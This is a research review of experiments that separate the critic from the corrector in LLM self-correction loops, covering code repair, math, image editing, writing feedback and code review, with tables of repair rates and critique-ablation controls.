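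Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finding mistakes, not correcting them. But even when given the true location of the mistake, PaLM 2 failed to correct 56% of the wrong answers on object tracking and 82% on arithmetic. This may be partly because the procedure allows only one restart, so a new mistake later in the solution goes uncorrected.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* raises the more basic objection that continuing from a correct beginning takes only the skills a model needs to solve the problem itself. PaLM 2 saw neither a critique nor its wrong step when it rewrote that step. The experiment therefore shows that a model can often finish a problem from a sound start, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can follow advice.

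Location seems to help much less when the corrector can still see the faulty solution. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini corrected 16.9% of its errors when it was shown its old solution and told that the answer was wrong. When a trained detector also marked the suspect words, GPT-4o-mini corrected 19.9%, which the paper describes as close to the result with the true locations. Both conditions include the verdict, so the three extra points come from the location alone, which makes this baseline stricter than a random restart. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, hints about location lowered the correction rate of all three models, but a model had written those hints, and some were probably wrong.

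These experiments used different models and tasks, so the old solution may not explain the whole contrast with PaLM 2. But it plausibly explains part of the contrast, since Cheng and colleagues found evidence that failed attempts bias new answers toward the same errors.

### Better critiques of code, and the option of starting again

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) replaced one critic with another, using critics who wrote explanations. A model wrote Python programs, and the experimenters ran them against tests. When a program failed, a critic read the task, the program and the error message and explained the fault in two or three sentences. The corrector then wrote a new program. Since the tests flagged every failing program, the critic only had to diagnose the fault.

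A repaired program doesn't prove that the critique was useful, because a fresh attempt might have passed as well. Olausson and colleagues therefore compared repair with *resampling*, which means writing new programs from scratch, and allowed both methods the same number of programs. If a model writes $n_p$ first programs and $n_{fr}$ repairs of each, the comparison is with

$$k = n_p + n_p\cdot n_{fr}$$

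fresh programs. On APPS, a collection of programming problems from introductory to competition level, GPT-4 wrote ten first programs and one repair of each. Its pass rate was 1.05 times the rate for 20 fresh programs. With two first programs and ten repairs of each, the pass rate was only 0.97 times that of 22 fresh ones. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on APPS at any setting.

For these models, revising was roughly as good as starting again, and making several different first attempts helped more than repairing one attempt many times. Comparing the methods by the number of programs generated slightly favours repair, because it leaves out the computation used for critiques. But Olausson and colleagues found the same trends when they counted all the generated text.

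They then replaced the weaker models' critiques with critiques from stronger models. The table shows the percentage of repair attempts that passed the tests. HumanEval is a set of short programming exercises.

| Corrector and test | Its own critiques | Critiques by GPT-3.5 | Critiques by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama, HumanEval | 9.1 | 20.1 | 39.3 |
| Code Llama, APPS | 1.1 | 2.2 | – |
| GPT-3.5, APPS | 4.7 | – | 11.5 |

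Every stronger critic at least doubled the success rate, and using one also beat resampling from the weaker model. But on APPS, Code Llama still failed in about 98% of its attempts with GPT-3.5's critiques, so the doubling doesn't show that the critic was the main obstacle.

The swap also changed something besides the critic. When one model played both roles, Olausson and colleagues sampled jointly, so the model wrote the critique $f$ and the repaired program $r$ in one generation, as in a merged loop. Here $\psi$ is the task, $p$ the failing program and $e$ the error message:

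$$(f, r) \sim M(\psi, p, e)$$

With two models they had to sample separately. The critic $M_F$ wrote first, and the corrector $M_P$ then read the finished critique:

$$f \sim M_F(\psi, p, e), \qquad r \sim M_P(\psi, p, e, f)$$

Some of the improvement could therefore come from splitting the generation in two. The gains are probably too large for this to explain all of them. It also can't explain why Code Llama improved further with GPT-4's critiques than with GPT-3.5's, because both conditions used separate sampling.

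#### Human critiques

A smaller experiment avoids the problem. Olausson and colleagues took 40 failing programs written by GPT-4 and recruited 16 people, nearly all graduate students, to explain the faults. Each program received two human critiques and two from GPT-4. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each critique, always in a separate step from the critique itself. The share of repairs that passed was 33.3% with GPT-4's critiques and 52.6% with the human ones. On the competition problems, the shares were 3.67% and 14.67%.

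The human critiques were more accurate. Olausson and colleagues read all the critiques and found that 32 of GPT-4's 80 were obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. Only two human critiques contained blocks of code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 wasn't simply copying a solution from them.

The average hides large differences between programs. Human critiques led to more passing repairs than GPT-4's for 20 programs, fewer for 5, and the same number for 15. For one program, all 50 repairs from GPT-4's critiques failed and all 50 from the human critiques passed. For nine others, none of the 100 repairs passed. Either both people had missed the fault in those nine programs, or GPT-4 couldn't write the program even with a sound explanation.

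Next to each program, the participants saw the error message and two of GPT-4's critiques, which they were free to use. GPT-4 therefore achieved 52.6% with critiques by people who had its help, and people working without that help might have done worse.

### A critic that has seen the solution

Human critiques still contain mistakes, which could cause the remaining failures. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out by giving the critic the correct answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution. The loop ended when the solver (the model that answers and then corrects itself) gave the right answer, or after ten rounds. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking.

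Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback on nine tasks: AIME 2024 competition mathematics, MATH-500, two tests of factual knowledge, the multiple-choice tests MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA, and two kinds of five-digit multiplication. The simplest feedback was only a statement that the solver's answer was wrong. The second kind was a critique that the solver wrote of its own attempt after seeing the correct answer, and the third was a critique written by GPT-4.1 mini. A filter masked the final answer before the solver tried again.

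Full critiques helped much more than the bare verdict. With critiques from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-4-Maverick gained 26.7 points on AIME, reaching 73.3%, and 10.6 points on GPQA, reaching 96.5%. But progress slowed after two to four rounds, and the solvers levelled off below the *target accuracy*, the accuracy a solver would reach if it made full use of the feedback. The target can be below 100% because the feedback may be flawed. Even the best solvers ended 15–25% below it on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA.

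To find out why problems remained unsolved, Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the failures of the two Claude solvers on four tasks. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of failures to the solver not following good feedback, depending on the task and solver. Its labels agreed with those of human annotators 96% of the time. On MMLU Pro and the trivia test, though, it attributed a quarter or more of the failures to the feedback, so critiques written with access to the correct answer were still far from perfect. The 100% figures are for AIME, which had only 30 problems, most of which the better solvers got right.

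The paper calls these failures "feedback resistance", which suggests that the solver could have complied. No model got above 20% on one type of multiplication problem, where solvers had to apply the rules of base 16. A solver that understands the critique but can't do the arithmetic would produce the same kind of record as one that ignores it.

The multiple-choice results are better evidence that solvers failed to use the feedback. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by the fourth try at the latest. Llama-4-Maverick reached only about 86% accuracy after ten rounds when it was told only whether its answer was correct. Jiang and colleagues saw models return to the same one or two options round after round.

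They examined several possible causes and found no clear pattern. Solvers that were more confident in their first answers were no less likely to improve. Answers about familiar subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, were neither easier nor harder to correct, and the number of reasoning steps made little difference. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so unusually difficult questions can't be the explanation. Raising the temperature each round helped little. Discarding answers that the solver had already tried helped more, but scores stayed below the target.

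That list omits another possible cause, the old attempts, which every solver reread in each round. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. After a failed call and its error message entered the record, the models' most likely next output was exactly the same call in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the record, regardless of what the error message contained. If larger models behave similarly, some apparent resistance to feedback is copying, and removing the old attempt might help more than improving the critique.

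### Measuring both parts on the same images

The most complete separation so far comes from image generation. In *LEDGE*, Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which a critic model that reads both images and text compares a generated image with its prompt and writes an instruction. An editing model then changes the image. The prompts come from GenEval, a benchmark that specifies which objects an image must show and their number, colour and position. A detector program reports which of these requirements the image fails.

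From these reports, Agarwal and colleagues compiled oracle instructions automatically. If the prompt asks for four handbags and the detector finds two, the instruction is to add two more, "leaving exactly four handbags". They then kept the images and the editor fixed and compared the oracle's instructions $I^*$ with the critic's instructions $I_C$. With $S$ as the GenEval score after editing, they define two quantities:

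$$\text{instruction gap} = S(I^*) - S(I_C)$$

$$\text{editor gap} = \frac{\text{failed images still unrepaired under } I^*}{\text{all failed images}}$$

The main test used 2,212 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old image generator, of which 1,324 failed. The ordinary critic was Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Instructions from | Score (%) | Repairs | Right images damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 42.2 | – | – |
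| One generic instruction | 49.9 | 246 | 63 |
| Ordinary critic | 50.9 | 226 | 23 |
| Trained critic | 59.4 | 420 | 18 |
| Oracle | 64.3 | 512 | 0 |

The instruction gap is therefore 13.4 points. Even with the oracle's instructions, the editor failed to repair 812 of the 1,324 failed images, an editor gap of 61.3%. The two gaps have different units, but they can be compared in numbers of images. Replacing the ordinary critic with the oracle gained 286 repairs and still left 812 failures. On images from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the editor repaired 209 of 644 failures with the oracle's instructions, an editor gap of 67.5%.

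The generic instruction quoted the prompt and asked for the image to match it. With this instruction, the editor repaired slightly more images than it did with the critic's instructions, but damaged almost three times as many. The critic therefore helped mainly by leaving good images alone. It identified the right kind of error and the right object in only 39% of the failed images. It approved 12% of them and set aside another 35% for review, which left those images unchanged. When an image had too few objects, the critic asked the editor to remove objects more often than to add them.

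#### A trained critic

The oracle needs the benchmark's own verdict, so it can't run in a real system, but it can label training data. Agarwal and colleagues generated new images from separate prompts, labelled them with the oracle, and trained the critic to list every error in a fixed format. The trained critic listed exactly the right edits for 70.8% of failed images, compared with 33.3% for the same model using that format without training. With the same editor, the trained critic closed 63% of the instruction gap.

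A fixed program turns both the trained critic's lists and the oracle's into instructions, so the two differ only in their diagnoses. The ordinary critic also differs in format, because it could report only one error per image. More than a quarter of the failures in the training data needed two edits, so this limit probably accounts for part of the 13.4-point gap.

#### Checks on the result

A second editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, gave an instruction gap of 13.3 points and an editor gap of 60.6%, so the findings don't depend on one editor. Agarwal and colleagues also tried resampling on 600 of the images. Regenerating failed images from scratch fixed 16% of them, while editing with the oracle's instructions fixed 37%. For counting errors, though, a new image worked in 15 of 58 cases and an oracle edit in only 13. A better critic would help little there, because the editor is bad at adding the right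 number of objects.

The human check is less favourable. One annotator, who didn't know which method had produced each image, looked at 40 apparent repairs per method and accepted 80% of the ordinary critic's, 60% of the trained critic's and 70% of the oracle's. Scaling the repairs by these rates and subtracting the damage gives about 158, 234 and 358 real corrections. On this estimate, the trained critic's advantage over the ordinary one shrinks from 9.0% of all images to 3.4%. The samples are small, but a smaller advantage makes sense because the same detector supplied the training labels and scored the results, so some "repairs" may pass the detector without fixing the image.

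The oracle isn't a strict upper limit either, because 56 of the ordinary critic's 226 repairs were on images that the oracle's instructions had failed to fix. The oracle gives one valid instruction where several might work, so the editor could have fixed at least some of the 812 images with a different one.

### Larger critics and larger correctors

Writing tasks have no correct answer from which to build an oracle, but researchers can still swap models of different sizes. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, changed the critic while keeping the reviser fixed, and vice versa, on 1,000 prompts from WritingBench. Judge models rated each critique on its own and separately rated how closely the new draft followed it. The benchmark's scorer measured how much the draft improved.

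In all five comparisons, critiques from larger critics received ratings 0.10 to 0.33 points higher on a ten-point scale than those from smaller critics. But the drafts improved by only 0.02 to 0.15 points more with the larger critics. When larger and smaller correctors worked from identical critiques, the larger ones improved the drafts by 0.31 to 0.56 points more.

Those ranges exaggerate the contrast, because some of the corrector swaps involved a much bigger jump in size, such as from 3 to 70 billion parameters. In two cases, the jump was the same for both roles:

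| First draft by | Size change | Adherence, larger critic | Improvement, larger critic | Adherence, larger corrector | Improvement, larger corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 to 32 billion | −0.223 | +0.094 | +1.001 | +0.314 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 to 70 billion | +0.005 | +0.146 | +1.094 | +0.322 |

The corrector still matters more here, by a factor of about three for Qwen and two for Llama, but the effect of a larger critic is not negligible.

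For two of the Qwen correctors, the larger critic's advice even lowered adherence. In one example from Kim and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter corrector revised a martial-arts story. The smaller critic suggested a few local changes, such as adding a rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the corrector made most of them. The larger critic suggested coordinated changes to the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. Its critique scored higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the corrector made only scattered parts of these changes, and adherence fell from 8.75 to 3.50. Kim and colleagues call this a *reachability gap*. They chose their four examples to show the effect, so we can't use them to judge how common it is.

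Some of the larger correctors' gains may come from their being better writers, since a better writer usually produces a better second draft with or without a critique. These comparisons don't subtract what each corrector would have achieved without one. The higher adherence scores suggest that larger correctors did make more use of the critiques, but they don't measure how much of the improvement came from doing so.

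*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) does include a condition without feedback. A large and a small model rewrote faulty responses with and without it, and the researchers checked whether each rewrite had solved the problem. On artificially corrupted responses, feedback raised the large model's success from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. On more natural data, the large model went from 70% to 89% and the small one from 26% to 53%. The small model therefore gained more from feedback, which at first sight conflicts with Kim and colleagues' study, where the larger correctors gained more.

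Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. The large model had less to gain because it solved most of the problems without help. On the artificial data, feedback resolved about 68% of the cases the large model had left unsolved without it, and about 61% for the small model. On the natural data, the figures were about 63% and 36%. By that measure, the larger corrector makes better use of feedback in both studies. The small model depends more on feedback because it finds fewer of the problems on its own.

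### How much the oracle gives away

If an oracle critique contains the answer, the corrector only has to copy it, and the experiment overstates both the corrector's ability and the value of a better critic. If the experimenters withhold too much information to prevent this, the critique may become too vague to use, and they may blame the corrector for failing to follow it.

Jiang and colleagues faced both risks. Their filter masked the final answer but left the intermediate steps, so on a mathematics problem the critique could lead the solver almost to the answer. For multiplication, they also had to hide the partial products, or the solver would only have had to add them up. Some of the 26.7 points that Llama-4-Maverick gained on AIME may therefore come from receiving parts of the solution.

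An example from their paper illustrates the opposite risk. Llama-4-Scout answered "wheat" to a question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The critique contained an instruction to review the historical timeline and work out which crop came first. The model answered "wheat" again, and the paper presents this as a case of resistance. But without knowledge of the history, a model could have used this critique only as a hint to pick another option.

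*RefineBench* (2025) shows a different kind of leak. Models revised their responses over several rounds, at first with no outside help. When the experimenters gave them the full checklist of criteria, which described what to fix but not how, scores after five rounds were 43.6 points higher for Llama-3.1-70B and 44.5 points higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper concludes that the models can revise well but struggle to see what needs fixing. However, the benchmark grades responses with the same checklist, so the models also learned how their work would be graded. If nobody could have guessed a criterion from the task, a model that misses it lacks information and hasn't failed at critique.

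Leaks in the oracle's critiques make the gain from better critiques look too large. But errors that remain even after a critique that leaks information are stronger evidence that the corrector is weak, provided the critique was clear and correct.

### Why the bottleneck moves

Tyen et al. and Olausson et al. conclude that the critic is the bottleneck, while Jiang et al. conclude that it is the corrector. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. The table shows repairs as a percentage of errors, except for Olausson et al., whose figures are percentages of repair attempts.

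| Experiment | Weaker critiques | Better critiques | Still wrong with better critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues, object tracking: random or true location | 20 | 44 | 56 |
| Olausson and colleagues, GPT-4's programs: own or human critiques | 33 | 53 | 47 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, older generator: ordinary critic or oracle | 17 | 39 | 61 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, newer generator: ordinary critic or oracle | 9 | 32 | 68 |

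In all four rows, better critiques raise the number of repairs by more than half, but about half or more of the errors remain. The first two columns together show a critic problem and the last column shows a corrector problem, and the relative size of the two changes with the task. With the trained critic, Agarwal and colleagues closed 87% of the instruction gap for object position but 41% for counting, where even the oracle's instructions repaired only 19% of the failures.

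The value of improving one part also depends on the other. Suppose the critic correctly diagnoses half of all errors and the corrector fixes half of those, so the loop repairs 25%. Making either part perfect would raise this to 50%, and making both perfect would raise it to 100%. Each improvement alone adds 25 percentage points, but together they add 75, and no swap lets us attribute the extra 25 to one part.

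Real loops are less regular than this multiplication suggests. In *LEDGE*, replacing the first editor with FLUX.1 Kontext added 5 repairs with the ordinary critic's instructions, 30 with the trained critic's and 10 with the oracle's. Some of that variation may be chance. Because of the reachability gap, a more demanding critique can also lower the corrector's success rate, so the best critic for a strong corrector may not be the best for a weak one.

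A developer who wants to know which part to improve therefore can't rely on a result from another task or another pair of models. The direct test is to run all four combinations of old and new critics and correctors on the same saved actions. Two more runs, in which each corrector revises without a critique, would show how many of the repairs needed one.

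## What happens when the critique is removed or changed

A correction that follows a critique isn't necessarily due to it, because a second look at the work may be enough to improve it. To measure the difference, researchers keep the first attempt and the corrector the same and leave out the critique. Let $S_0$ be the score of the first attempt, $S(c)$ the score of a revision made with critique $c$, and $S(\varnothing)$ the score of a revision made without one. Then

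$$S(c)-S_0=\big[S(\varnothing)-S_0\big]+\big[S(c)-S(\varnothing)\big]$$

The first bracket is the benefit of a second pass, and the second is the *critique gain*, a term from *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026). A whole-loop score measures only their sum.

### Choosing a comparison

Leaving out the critique removes the diagnosis, the hint that something is wrong, and the encouragement to make real changes. Researchers can separate these effects by changing the critique instead of deleting it. A generic critique gives every draft the same advice, such as to be clearer or more accurate, without naming a fault. A shuffled critique comes from the same critic but is about a different draft, so it has the usual style but the wrong content. A false critique is about the right draft but gives wrong reasons.

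Kim and colleagues ran three of these controls on WritingBench. In every condition, Qwen3-8B revised the same first drafts, which had an average score of 72.33 out of 100.

| Critique given to the corrector | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic | +1.01 |
| Shuffled, from the trained critic | +0.55 |
| From gpt-oss-120B, without special training | +1.49 |
| From a critic trained for this corrector | +2.78 |

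The second pass accounts for about a third of the gain with the trained critic and about two-thirds of the gain with gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model, whose advice therefore added only half a point. Generic advice added almost nothing, but in *LEDGE* the generic instruction repaired slightly more images than the ordinary critic's specific instructions.

Shuffled critiques did worse than no critique, probably because the corrector tried to follow advice meant for another text. Comparing only against shuffled critiques therefore overstates how much a critique helps. The trained critic's matched critiques beat shuffled ones by 2.23 points, but 0.42 of those points reflect the harm done by the shuffled critiques.

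*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), an early study, tested GPT-4 on graph coloring, where a solver must color the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same color. The content and correctness of the criticism seemed largely irrelevant to how well repeated prompting worked. One possible reason is that GPT-4 was too bad at graph coloring to act on correct criticism, so correct criticism helped it no more than incorrect criticism. The result may not hold for current models.

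#### Equal computation

Kim and colleagues' controls don't account for the computation used to write a critique. A stricter test would give the condition without a critique that much additional computation for more revisions or fresh attempts.

*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) comes closer to this with agents. After a first attempt, the agent made eight more, either with a critic's diagnosis or from scratch, under the same limit on generated text. The attempts with a diagnosis received consistently higher rewards. But without a critic, the agent started over instead of revising, so part of the advantage could come from building on the earlier attempt.

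### Early results

In their 2023 study, Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine with specific feedback, generic feedback and no feedback. On code optimization, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively. Feedback that named no particular fault thus gave nearly half of the 2.7-point benefit. On sentiment reversal (rewriting a review to express the opposite opinion), the scores were 43.2, 31.2 and 0.

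The zero is hard to interpret. Turning a favorable review into a hostile one isn't difficult, so a complete failure suggests that the corrector lacked some basic instruction that the feedback normally supplied. If so, the test shows that the loop depended on its feedback prompt, but it is weak evidence about whether finding faults helps.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to revise answers both with and without a critique. The task was to summarize one aspect of a text. In one example, the model had to describe the setting of a story about "king Steve" from the video game Minecraft. The first answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the revised answer adds this.

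Revising from a critique and revising directly both clearly improved on larger models' first answers. Small models gained little or nothing from either, and did especially badly when they couldn't keep their original answer. Revising from a critique beat direct revision only when the model first wrote several critiques and picked the one it rated most helpful, which took extra computation. When Saunders and colleagues instead had the model write eight direct revisions and choose the best, the results were at least competitive and possibly better. The measurements were noisy, but they provide no evidence that critiques were the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

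Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this most directly in *Constitutional AI* (2022), under the heading "Are Critiques Necessary?" In their method, a model criticizes its own reply to a harmful request according to a written principle, then revises the reply. The revisions are later used to train other models. The researchers compared revisions made with and without a critique, using a model trained to score harmlessness. Critiques improved the scores for small models. They made no noticeable difference for large ones, although the scores with critiques were always slightly higher.

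The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first replies. This may be partly because each principle included an instruction for the revision as well as one for the critique, so the corrector had guidance even when the critique was flawed.

The researchers kept the critiques anyway, because critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help the model notice subtler harms. The experiment casts doubt on the first reason. If a large model writes about equally harmless revisions with and without a critique, a reader has little reason to treat the critique as an explanation of the revision. The critique is still a useful record of what the model wrote about its reply, which a person can check for accuracy.

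### Stronger correctors need the critique less

The study *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* lets us estimate how many successful corrections needed their feedback. Let $p_0$ be the success rate without feedback and $p_1$ the rate with it. If feedback never stops a model from fixing something it would have fixed alone, the share of successes that needed the feedback is

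$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

On the real conversations, feedback raised the success rate from 26% to 53% for the small model (Qwen3-8B) and from 70% to 89% for the large one (Gemini 3 Flash). The share of successful corrections that depended on feedback was therefore 51% for the small model and 21% for the large one. When the large model fixes a problem after receiving feedback, there is about a four in five chance that it would have done so anyway. A successful correction is thus weaker evidence that the critique helped when the corrector is stronger, even though strong models do use feedback well on the problems they can't fix alone. If people collect critiques for later use by keeping those that preceded a success, they will keep more critiques that contributed nothing as correctors improve.

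The figures from real conversations are less reliable than they look because they depend on an AI judge's verdicts about whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint. Those verdicts agreed only weakly with human annotators' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Only one of the two revisions was written with access to the complaint, so the judge may have favored that revision for visibly complying with it.

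The artificial data are more reliable, with a kappa of 0.81. To create them, the researchers had a model insert a known error into a good response. In one example, a database command meant to delete only inactive users lost that condition, so it would have deleted every user. On these data, only about 10% of the large model's successes depended on the feedback.

#### How much of the critique matters

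The artificial errors also made it possible to give the corrector less information. The table shows the percentage of errors fixed.

| Feedback | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Only that a problem exists | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

The paper reports the small model's rate without feedback as 49.2% here and 42.7% elsewhere. For the large model, each extra piece of information added about 3 points, so a bare warning gave more than a third of the total benefit. For the small model, nearly half of the benefit came from the last step, when the feedback supplied the solution. At that step the corrector mostly had to follow an instruction, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could use a diagnosis.

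*CriticGen* (2026) removed parts of the critique from the examples used to train a model that scores, explains and rewrites answers. With complete examples, 73.5% of the rewrites were improvements, compared with 60.5% without the reasons and 61.6% without the suggested edits. Both parts were useful in training, but the result doesn't show what happens when one part of the critique is removed after training.

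#### Judges that miss the benefit

The result of comparing revisions made with and without a critique also depends on how researchers score them. In the feedback study, feedback made the large model's revisions of artificially damaged responses worse, as judged by a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini compared the two revisions of each response and rated the one made without feedback better in 37.8% of cases, the one made with feedback better in 27.2%, and the rest as ties.

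The researchers then looked at the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. The judge picked the corrected revision 54.6% of the time, and this fell to 34% on real conversations. Revisions made without feedback contained more style changes, which the judge apparently favored over a corrected fact. An experiment that scores general quality can therefore miss a benefit of the critique, especially when the judge has trouble detecting the same errors as the corrector.

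### Small gains and harmful critiques

Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because their answers are definite. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight solutions to each problem and revise each one over four rounds. In every round, the model continued or rewrote its solution, criticized it and corrected it. They took the most common of the eight final answers as the result. To test the critique's effect, they repeated the procedure with a corrector that received only the solution.

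The paper reports percentages, but some of the tests are very short. Converted into numbers of problems solved, the results are as follows.

| Test and number of problems | 7B model, no critique | 7B model, critique | 1.5B model, no critique | 1.5B model, critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 30 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| AIME 2025, 30 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| AMC, 40 | 26 | 27 | 11 | 13 |
| MATH500, 500 | 402 | 408 | 278 | 290 |

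The smaller model's rise from 0% to 6.67% on AIME 2025 amounts to two problems, though the paper offers it as evidence that critiques are especially useful to weak models. An unrelated setting can change a score by as much. When Bilal and colleagues gave the same model a fifth round of revision, its AMC score fell from 13 problems to 11, exactly cancelling the apparent benefit of the critique.

The direction of the results is more convincing than their size. Across five tests, including OlympiadBench, the critique helped in nine of ten comparisons and tied in the other, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. It's unclear why it helped. Bilal and colleagues conclude that the critique did more than increase the amount of generated text, but the version without critiques made two calls to the model per round instead of three. They didn't replace the missing call, so the experiment can't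 rule out extra computation as the cause.

İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, equalized the number of attempts and added a placebo control. Small code models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, retried 40 hard cases, each pairing a model with a programming task. One prompt contained information drawn from the models' real errors. The placebo prompt had the same layout but no information relevant to the task. İşcan decided in advance to credit the error information only if it beat both a retry without help and the placebo.

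With four programs per case, the models passed the visible tests in 10 cases with the error information and in 12 with the placebo. This result fails the rule, but İşcan is right not to conclude that the two prompts are equally good, because 40 cases are too few to rule out a modest real advantage for the error information. The models were also far smaller than those in most studies of self-revision, and may have been unable to use any diagnosis, however good.

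Critiques sometimes make results worse. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), a system answered 100 fairly simple database questions. Its pass rate was 59% with critiques and 64% without them. When the system could also refine its code over several rounds, the rates were 61% and 68%. The critic flagged unlikely situations, such as a search that returns no rows, and rewriting the code to handle them introduced new errors. Removing both critique and refinement also cut the time from 357 seconds to 25. The paper recommends using critiques only for complex tasks, which is reasonable, although differences of 5 and 7 questions out of 100 could be partly due to chance.

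### What explanations and fixes add in code review

A code review system may need only a verdict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) tested what a fuller critique adds by asking six models whether short Python and Java programs met written requirements. One prompt asked for only a verdict, a second for a verdict and an explanation, and a third for a verdict, an explanation and a fix.

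The longer prompts led the models to reject more correct programs. The models wrongly rejected 10.6% when they gave only a verdict, 14.0% when they also explained it, and 16.0% when they added a fix. They caught about 99% of the buggy programs in all three cases. So asking a model for a critique makes it somewhat more likely to find fault, rather than just recording a judgement it would have made anyway.

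Farrag was repeating an experiment by Jin and Chen, who had found a much larger effect, an average rise from 41.9% to 60.7%. Newer models probably account for some of the difference, but the two studies also used different settings. The correctness labels were also unreliable. The code in one of the original test sets defined its checks but never ran them, and even after a first round of cleaning, Farrag found 79 programs labeled correct that failed on valid inputs. With the labels corrected, wrongful rejections rose only from 3.7% to 5.9%.

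The effect was also smaller in stronger models. Replacing a bare verdict with the full critique raised wrongful rejections by 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are from before the final correction of the labels.

When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their fixes passed the tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the two most thorough sets of tests. AI judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. These were short programs with known faults, so the rates are likely to be lower in large projects. Farrag also never asked for a fix without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether explaining the fault improved the fix.

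#### Edits to correct programs

When a model wrongly rejects a correct program, its edit may break the program. Of 406 such edits, 335 still passed the tests, 50 failed them and 21 didn't run, so 17.5% broke the program. After Farrag removed the programs that turned out to be defective, 35 of the remaining 121 edits, or 28.9%, broke the program. This second estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 44%.

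These are the quantities in the identity for net change, so we can use them to estimate what would happen if a system applied every edit automatically. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are buggy. The models would repair about 9 of them, but they would also wrongly reject about 5 of the 90 correct programs and break 1 or 2. The net gain would be about 7 or 8 working programs. This gain shrinks as the original code improves, and at these rates automatic editing would do more harm than good once about 98% of the programs were correct to begin with. A developer who tests each edit before accepting it can avoid much of the damage.

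### Whether the stated reason is true

Removing a critique shows whether having one made a difference, but not whether the critique was right. A false critique can still help by making the corrector recheck the work, and removing a true one may change nothing if the corrector would have found the fault anyway.

Bilal and colleagues include an example of a corrector reaching the right answer despite a faulty critique, though they don't present it that way. A model had to find an angle in a triangle, and the correct answer was 28 degrees. In the second round, the model reached 28 by misusing a theorem about exterior angles. Without mentioning the theorem, the critique objected that the solution had overlooked a right angle, which the problem doesn't contain. It proposed the equation $124+x+90=180$, which would make the angle −34 degrees. The corrector ignored the equation, rebuilt the argument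 from the triangle's two equal sides, and got 28 again.

The paper calls this critique the pivotal intervention. The critique may well have caused the rewriting, and an experiment that removed it might show that the argument would have stayed faulty. But the answer was already right, and the critique gave a wrong reason, as in the cups-and-plates example.

The reason a critique gives can be easy to test in code. One program in Farrag's study was meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Claude Haiku's critique showed that the inputs 35 and 21 lead to a call with 14 and 21, which the program then repeats forever. A developer can check this by running the program on those numbers.

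Checks of this kind also showed that some critiques scored as false alarms were correct. Farrag examined every supposedly correct program that a model had rejected under the fullest prompt and found that 39 more were defective. In 29 of those cases, a model had already identified the defect in its explanation.

A coding agent in the same study was allowed to run programs but rarely did so to test its own objections. It executed commands in 171 of 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. A successful run showed that the fix worked but gave no evidence that the original program was faulty. The agent rejected 26 of the 143 programs labelled correct. It could have tested those objections directly by running each original program on an input that was supposed to break it.

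## What reading the traces shows

Experiments that swap or remove a critique give averages over many runs. To find out what went wrong in one case, someone has to read the action, the critique and the correction side by side. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues did this by hand for 70 Self-Refine cases from code optimization and grade-school math, half successes and half failures.

Of the failures, 33% were attributed to critiques that put the error in the wrong place, 61% to critiques that proposed an unsuitable fix, and only 6% to a corrector that carried out good advice badly. In 61% of the successes, an accurate critique led to a precise fix. In another 33%, the critique was partly wrong and the corrector fixed the problem anyway.

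Such a count needs critiques that are written separately. If a model only rewrites a slow program and the new version is just as slow, nobody can tell whether the plan was unsuitable or the model carried out a good plan badly.

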